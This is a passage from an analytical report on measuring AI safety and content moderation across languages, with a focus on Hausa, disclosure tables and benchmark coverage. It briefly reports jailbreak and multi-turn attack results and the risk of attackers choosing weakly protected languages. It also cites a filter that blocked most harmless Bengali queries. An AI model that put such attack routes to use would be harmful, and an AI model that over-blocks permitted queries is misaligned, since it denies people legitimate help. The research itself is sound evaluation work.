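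Moderator counts are a rough guide to how much checking happens. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out that platforms rarely state how many hours moderators work, and that some count a person who speaks three languages three times. A moderator needs only upper-intermediate skill in a language (level B2) to count as speaking it. Some figures are also inconsistent. The centre's table lists 1,088 English-speaking moderators for X but only 1,059 in total.

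The reporting templates cover only the EU's 24 official languages. They leave out Catalan, which has more speakers than Danish, and Arabic, Turkish and Russian, which many EU residents speak. They also leave out Hausa. Meta says it has additional reviewers for EU content in other languages and covers more than 80 languages worldwide, but it gives no numbers for them.

### Accuracy figures by language

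The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official language. Meta's report for the first half of 2025 measured accuracy by the overturn rate, the share of automated removals that Meta later reversed. On Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Italian was second highest at 23.1%, so high rates were not limited to small languages.

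The overturn rate can be misleading because Meta reverses a removal only if something alerts it to the mistake. Ignoring the few reversals of correct removals, the rate is:

$$\text{overturn rate} = \text{share of removals that are wrong} \times \text{share of wrong removals reversed}$$

Suppose 20% of removals are wrong in each of two languages. In one, the platform reverses 80% of the mistakes, so the overturn rate is 16%. In the other, few people appeal and reviewers have trouble reading the posts, so the platform reverses 25% of the mistakes and the overturn rate is 5%. Moderation in the second language looks about three times as accurate. Irish had one of the lowest overturn rates on Facebook, 6.3%, when Meta had no Irish-speaking reviewers. The true error rate may have been low, or reviewers may have failed to recognise the errors.

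Overturn rates also don't measure how many harmful posts stay up. The new standard format is better because it requires platforms to report recall, or sensitivity. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports and found that many did not follow the rules. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content.

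The overall figures show why recall matters. Facebook reported accuracy of 100% to four decimal places but recall of only 52%. Both can be correct, because accuracy also counts the harmless posts the system leaves alone. If one post in 20,000 broke the rules, a system that caught about half of the violations could still be 99.99% accurate. YouTube reported accuracy of 98.9% for users' content, with recall of 0.15%. An AI company that published only the accuracy of its safety classifier in each language could hide an equally large weakness.

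Platforms calculate these figures themselves, and outsiders cannot easily check them. X reported a recall of 98.7%, whereas Tonneau and colleagues had found most hateful tweets still online in early 2023. The two results cover different years and kinds of violation, so they do not directly contradict each other. But Trujillo and colleagues also found large gaps between platforms' reports and the EU database where they must record individual decisions. YouTube, for example, reported removing or restricting users' content about 30 million times under its own rules, but the database contained only 170,000 such decisions.

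### The move to AI moderation in 2025 and 2026

Platforms now rely more on automated decisions and less on human reviewers. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 and 3,674 in the second half of 2025, although the counting rules changed in between. According to Social Media Today, TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of 2026. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review.

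In January 2025, Meta announced that it would use automated searches mainly for illegal content and serious violations, and wait for user reports before acting on less serious ones. It argued that its systems had been removing too many harmless posts. The Danish government centre cites research by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that found moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025. Fewer removals could mean fewer mistakes, more harmful posts left up, or both. Waiting for reports also puts small communities at a disadvantage if their members do not know how to report a post or do not expect a response.

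A platform's overall automation rate is a poor measure of how well AI handles language. In the first half of 2025, Meta automated about 81% of its removals of ordinary Facebook posts in the EU, but the share varied greatly by type of violation.

| Type of violation | Share of removals that were automated |
|---|---|
| Spam | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% |
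| Bullying and harassment | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% |

Software can often recognise nudity or repeated spam without understanding any words. Recognising threats and bullying depends much more on language and context, and people still made most of those decisions. Cutting reviewers is therefore likely to matter most for harms that depend on language.

Tonneau and colleagues argue that moderation without human review leaves up more hate and also removes more legitimate posts. They studied large languages, for which platforms can use sizeable teams of human moderators instead of AI. Most platforms have no human moderators for Maltese, so even a mediocre model could be an improvement. Nicholas and Bhatia note that Meta and Google have claimed for some time that their multilingual models can detect harmful content in dozens of languages. Published figures do not show whether the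 models can do this in the smallest languages. TikTok reported 94% recall for its automated moderation, but it breaks down its detailed figures by country, so they do not separate Maltese posts from English ones in Malta.

Replacing reviewers with software also removes a way to check that software. Meta says it uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers and human labels to test whether new tools are accurate. It has only one Maltese-speaking moderator, so no colleague can check that person's labels.

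## Local reports, community testing and published coverage

An AI company can learn about a failure in Hausa without sampling any traffic if a user reports it or a Hausa speaker finds it in a test. Outsiders can also check a company's or researcher's claims about a language against the evidence behind them.

### How many failures users report

A report is useful only if the user notices the failure, manages to send a report, and someone who understands the report reads it. The chances multiply:

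$$\text{useful reports} = F \times a \times b \times c$$

Here *F* is the number of failures, *a* is the chance that the user notices a failure, *b* is the chance that a user who notices one reports it, and *c* is the chance that someone at the company reads and understands the report.

No public figures for these chances by language seem to exist, so the percentages below are assumptions. The example again uses an assistant with 10 million English and 10,000 Hausa conversations a week, 1% of which contain a mistake.

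| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per week | 100,000 | 100 |
| Chance that the user notices | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that a user who notices sends a report | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that someone reads and understands the report | 90% | 50% |
| Useful reports per week | 900 | 0.1 |

The company gets 900 useful reports a week about English and one every ten weeks about Hausa. Most of the difference comes from Hausa's lower traffic, but it is nine times larger than traffic alone would make it because the same amount of traffic is less likely to produce a useful report in Hausa.

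Even so, user reports work better here than the uniform sample in the earlier example, which produced about one flagged Hausa mistake every 25 weeks. Users see every answer they get, so a reporting system can work even when very few of them use it.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that the assistant works well. At 0.1 useful reports a week, the company has a 37% chance of receiving none in ten weeks and would have to wait about 30 weeks for a 95% chance of receiving at least one. If a form in Hausa raised the chance of sending a report from 2% to 10%, and a Hausa-speaking employee read every report, the company would get one useful report a week.

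Neither change would help the mother in Kano, who has no reason to think the dose of fever syrup is wrong. A nurse might notice the error if the mother showed her the answer. Suppose health workers see 200 of the week's Hausa conversations, which contain two failures on average. If they notice 80% of the failures and report 90% of those to someone who reads Hausa, the company gets about 1.4 useful reports a week from only 2% of the conversations. But these reports would be mostly about health, and parents would have to agree to share their conversations.

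Local organisations can also press companies to make reporting easier. In *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, an article from Korea's AI Safety Institute and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), Song, Cho and colleagues (2026) write that developers often exclude speakers of low-resource languages from important decisions. They report that the organisation Ushahidi is documenting this problem to improve how people report AI failures and get them corrected. The article gives no reporting rates.

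### Tests written by native speakers

Native speakers can look for failures before users run into them, and they can write prompts that no translator would produce. Mustafa and Wu (2026) describe several recent projects that did this in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. For AraSafe (2025), 110 native Arabic speakers in eight countries supplied about 12,000 prompts. For BengaliMoralBench (2026), 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items, including some about good manners during planned power cuts and some about the difference between voluntary charity and zakat, the alms that Islam requires. A translated English ethics test would probably not include either subject.

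Local tests have also found failures that tests in formal language miss. IndoSafety (2025) identified seven kinds of harm specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. Models that seemed safe when prompted in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau.

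These differences can also come from how hard a test is. FLAMES, a Chinese test that draws on values such as harmony and benevolence, got unsafe answers from ChatGPT 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese tests. But the prompts in those two tests were simpler, so FLAMES may have got more unsafe answers partly because it was harder.

People who will use a system, or work with those who do, can contribute more than prompts. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed an evaluation called Samiksha with India's community health workers, known as ASHA workers. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers learned which terms people use and how long they want answers to be. The paper also notes that a health test translated from English may leave out what Indian users ask about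 tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries. A test for Kano could similarly use the names parents give medicines and the spoons they measure them with.

#### What such tests cost

RTP-LX, a toxicity test in 28 languages, paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts to each language. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions and outside funding.

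At these hourly rates, a small test would cost roughly $3,300 to $9,500 per language, or $166,000 to $473,000 for 50 languages. This assumes that speakers take 15 minutes to write each of 300 prompts and that two people each spend ten minutes judging every answer, for a total of 175 hours per language. The estimate leaves out recruitment, management and the higher pay that doctors or other specialists would expect.

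Translation is cheaper and can be improved. LinguaSafe, another safety test, combined machine translation with rewriting by a model and corrections by people. This reduced the share of translations with errors from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. A company could use corrected translations to compare languages and hire native writers for subjects that the English test leaves out.

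#### Who takes part, and on what terms

Volunteers and recruits rarely represent everyone who speaks a language. About two-thirds of AraSafe's contributors came from Egypt, and the other seven countries had about 37 contributors between them, an average of about five each. A failure specific to one of those countries could easily go unnoticed, even though the test has 12,000 prompts.

Results also depend on what participants are trying to do. In a challenge organised by Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. These examples are a useful list of problems to fix, but they do not show how often ordinary users see stereotypes, because the participants were looking for them.

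Some of this work is unpaid. A company that relies on volunteers gets free quality control from the people its product serves worst, and those people may have to read abusive material. For one Hausa dataset, researchers limited how many people labelled the same posts to protect the labellers, but this left them without a measure of the labels' reliability.

Communities also need to know what happens to their findings. Bhatia and colleagues write that technology companies consult outside experts only sporadically, and cite research in which civil society groups complained of poor communication and too little follow-up. UNDP supports projects in countries including Mexico, Namibia and Serbia in which local language communities help decide who owns the data and how to share any revenue. These arrangements give participants something in return, but take longer to set up than an online request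 for volunteers.

### Coverage claims for datasets and benchmarks

A dataset can cover 14 languages but contain very little usable material in one of them. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, published in August 2026, examined 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili or French to find out how often this happens. The researchers assessed each language separately and compared the descriptions in papers with the files people could obtain. Because some resources cover more than one language, this produced 25 assessments: seven for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French.

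The table shows the material found for six kinds of harm. "Native" means people wrote the material in the language, and "adapted" means native speakers adjusted a translation to local culture.

| Kind of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
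| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

A developer who wanted to test how a model responds to a suicidal user in Hausa would find no existing material to start from. For tests about wrong doses of medicine, the closest category would be misinformation, which also has no native Hausa material. The amount of text in a language does not fully explain these gaps. French has no native material on misinformation, but Swahili does because researchers in Kenya collected posts about an election.

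Some Hausa material has been described or advertised but not released. The paper for TukaBench, a test of jailbreaks in African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release had 300 when the researchers checked. Another project advertised 17,150 labelled tweets but never released them.

Swahili has the opposite problem, because the same material appears under several names. One political hate speech dataset takes all of its 101,014 items from three earlier collections, and some of the same tweets also appear in AfriHate. A model's results on two of these tests are therefore not independent.

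Translation quality can also vary within one dataset. UbuntuGuard, the African safety test on which several classifiers did badly, set a minimum translation score of 70 for its rules and conversations, and one native speaker checked 20 pairs of texts in each language. The Swahili rules scored 93.30 and the Hausa conversations 93.31. The Hausa rules scored only 66.37, but UbuntuGuard included them anyway, so some of the classifiers' errors in Hausa may come from badly translated rules.

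Only six of the 25 assessments found a published figure for how well human annotators agreed in the language assessed. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.75 for a Hausa dataset to 0.13 for a Swahili one. The Swahili dataset comes from a careful project that recruited local fact-checkers, so its low figure may mean the categories were hard to tell apart.

Apart from UbuntuGuard's synthetic conversations, almost all the Hausa and Swahili material consists of single messages. According to the audit, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) got harmful answers from recent commercial models 42% to 71% of the time in low-resource languages with attacks that ran over several turns. Rates in English were comparable, so the weakness is general, but existing Hausa tests would measure it poorly.

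The audit had only one person assess each language in each dataset. The researchers found the datasets by following citations and doing targeted searches, so they probably missed some. They could not establish whether missing data causes models to fail.

#### Benchmarks in many languages

Mustafa and Wu's review is broader, covering 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026. Of these, 27 test safety and ten test general ability. Seven of the safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the general ones. This shows that researchers can collect native material in these languages, but they have collected it much less often for safety testing.

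The review scores each benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine aspects of its design. The 27 safety benchmarks had their lowest average, 0.44, on dialects and mixed languages, and 18 of them scored zero. Only five systematically measured how often a system refuses or flags harmless text. In one of those, a filter designed to block unusual-looking attacks also blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages.

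A single average can hide such problems. On RabakBench, a test designed for Singapore, the WildGuard classifier had an F1 of 78.89 in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole) and 2.32 in Tamil. Their average, about 41, is far from both scores. However, low-resource languages do not always score lowest. In one hate speech competition, the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, and 0.81 in English. The Bodo labels were more consistent, which may have made the test easier.

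The review's scores are rough. Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu independently scored 12 of them. They gave the same score 51% of the time and were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but the scale only runs from 0 to 2. Agreement was especially poor on whether the data was native (a kappa of 0.21). They then resolved their disagreements and clarified the scoring rules. Mustafa also mentored the researchers who audited the Hausa, Swahili and French datasets, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

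Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 207 safety studies in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* and found that only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. They searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed local work.

### Coverage claims by developers

A developer can test a model in many languages without testing the task it was built for. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a safety classifier that applies rules written by its user. OpenAI tested it on a general knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages, and found that it did as well as the gpt-oss models it is based on. OpenAI warns that the exam measures the model's performance in chat, not in classifying content.

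On UbuntuGuard, the larger version of the same classifier did much worse in African languages than in English. The exam result was accurate, but it was not evidence of safe classification in Hausa.

Tests based on real requests come closer to actual use, but an overall improvement may not extend to every language. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real traffic and from people who tried to provoke failures. Suppose a test of this kind had 10,000 requests, 100 of them in Hausa, and the older model answered 10% of the requests in each language unsafely. If the new model's rate were 6% in other languages and 30% in Hausa, its overall rate would be about 6.2%. The company could correctly report a large improvement even though the rate in Hausa had tripled. A reader would need to know the number of Hausa requests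 and the rate of unsafe answers to them to rule this out.

Outside researchers sometimes test several companies' models together, which makes the companies easier to compare than when each one chooses its own languages and prompts. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluated seven models, including two image generators. Its multilingual tests covered 18 languages, fewer than the 24 official languages of the European Union.

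#### Testing the model and the product separately

What users see depends on both the model and any classifier that blocks its answers. In its July 2026 advice on weapons and hacking risks, the Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear which of the two causes the weaker protection outside English, and recommends testing them separately. An invented example shows why:

| | Unsafe answers by the model | Share that the classifier blocks | Unsafe answers that reach users |
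|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Hausa | 30% | 20% | 24% |

Testing only the product would show the 24% rate but not what to fix. If the classifier worked as well in Hausa as in English, the rate would fall to 3%. If only the model improved to its English level, the rate would fall to 4%. The company would need both improvements to reach the English rate. Testing only the model would also be misleading, because it would make English look ten times less safe than it is for users.

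The forum also advises companies to check automated graders separately in each language, and to report results by language, dialect, type of harm and disagreement between human raters. Since nobody can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, the forum suggests tiers, with full testing for high-priority languages and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. Hausa could belong in either tier, because the criteria include both number of speakers and available resources. The forum recommends covering more languages when testing for jailbreaks, because an attacker can choose any language that works.

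This advice comes from an industry group and does not bind its members. It also concerns dangerous knowledge, where testers need native fluency and technical expertise, and companies have good reason to keep prompts secret. Those restrictions make less sense for a test of children's medicine, where outside doctors could check the questions.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

At a summit in India in February 2026, leading AI companies made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and several Indian companies among those that made them.

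Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports a promise on testing across languages and cultures, under which companies and governments will work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, with "flexibility" in the choice of tools and methods. With that flexibility, a company could translate an English test into Hindi or hire Igala speakers to write a new one, and describe either as progress.

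The other promise is to publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use AI. According to the Asia Group, companies should do this by the next summit, which Switzerland plans to host in 2027, and will probably report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. The stated purpose is to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity. Such data could show how many Nigerian teachers use an assistant without showing how many people write to it in Hausa. If companies also published the number of conversations in each language, outsiders could better judge whether the language tests covered the right languages.

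Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the commitments as a possible first step towards binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute objected that many of the risks discussed at the summit were missing from the outcome. Bhatia and colleagues call the promise on languages a massive step forward, but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent tests, legal protection for researchers who run them in good faith, and regular publication of companies' own results. They note that existing access programmes let companies select their own evaluators.

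The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report moderation figures for each official EU language. The commitments contain nothing that specific, but a company could publish comparable figures about its AI assistant without a law requiring it.

### A sample disclosure table

A useful disclosure would let readers work out which failures an audit could have found in each language. The row below gives invented figures for an audit of one kind of failure, wrong medicine doses.

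| Language | Conversations audited | Grader sensitivity | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa (invented figures) | 4,000, one per user | 60% (95% interval: 50% to 70%) | 0.83% of conversations |

The sensitivity figure assumes that Hausa-speaking health workers labelled 100 wrong doses and the grader caught 60. The threshold uses the ten-case rule. At 60% sensitivity, the grader flags the required average of 20 failures when the sample of 4,000 contains about 33, or 0.83%. Because the grader's sensitivity is uncertain, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1%.

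Suppose 5% of Hausa conversations concern children's medicine and the model gives a wrong dose in 10% of those. Wrong doses would occur in 0.5% of all Hausa conversations, which is below the threshold. The grader would flag 12 on average, and the audit would have about a 76% chance of reaching ten flags.

The company should also state which rule it used. If health workers read every flagged answer, one confirmed wrong dose could be enough to start an investigation, and the threshold would fall to about 0.22%. Reporting how many conversations the company excluded and whether speakers had checked the language labels would also help. Results from written tests belong in a separate table because those tests do not measure how often failures occur in use. That table should show the number of prompts and whether native speakers wrote them.

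#### Cost

A company that already samples and labels conversations could fill in part of the table at very little cost by counting them by language. Measuring sensitivity for dozens of languages would cost more, and developers could object to the expense, but they could start with a few failures and languages and enter "not measured" elsewhere. A hospital in Kano that saw this entry would know not to assume that somebody had checked.

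#### Abuse

Attackers could use a low sensitivity figure to choose which language to use. This is a serious concern for weapons or hacking. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing methods and overall results while keeping sensitive test items private. A company could give exact figures for those risks to a government safety institute and publish only a broad range. But attackers can already translate their requests and try them, and researchers have published results that name languages with weak protection. The concern is much smaller for wrong doses, because nobody gains much from knowing that a grader misses them.

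#### Privacy

A count of conversations in a very small language could reveal that particular people use an assistant, especially if the company updated the table every week and readers could compare versions. The company could publish rounded figures once or twice a year and replace small counts with "fewer than 100". Readers would still know from that entry that the model could fail in almost one conversation in five without the audit reliably finding out, because the ten-case threshold for 100 conversations is about 19% even with a perfect grader.
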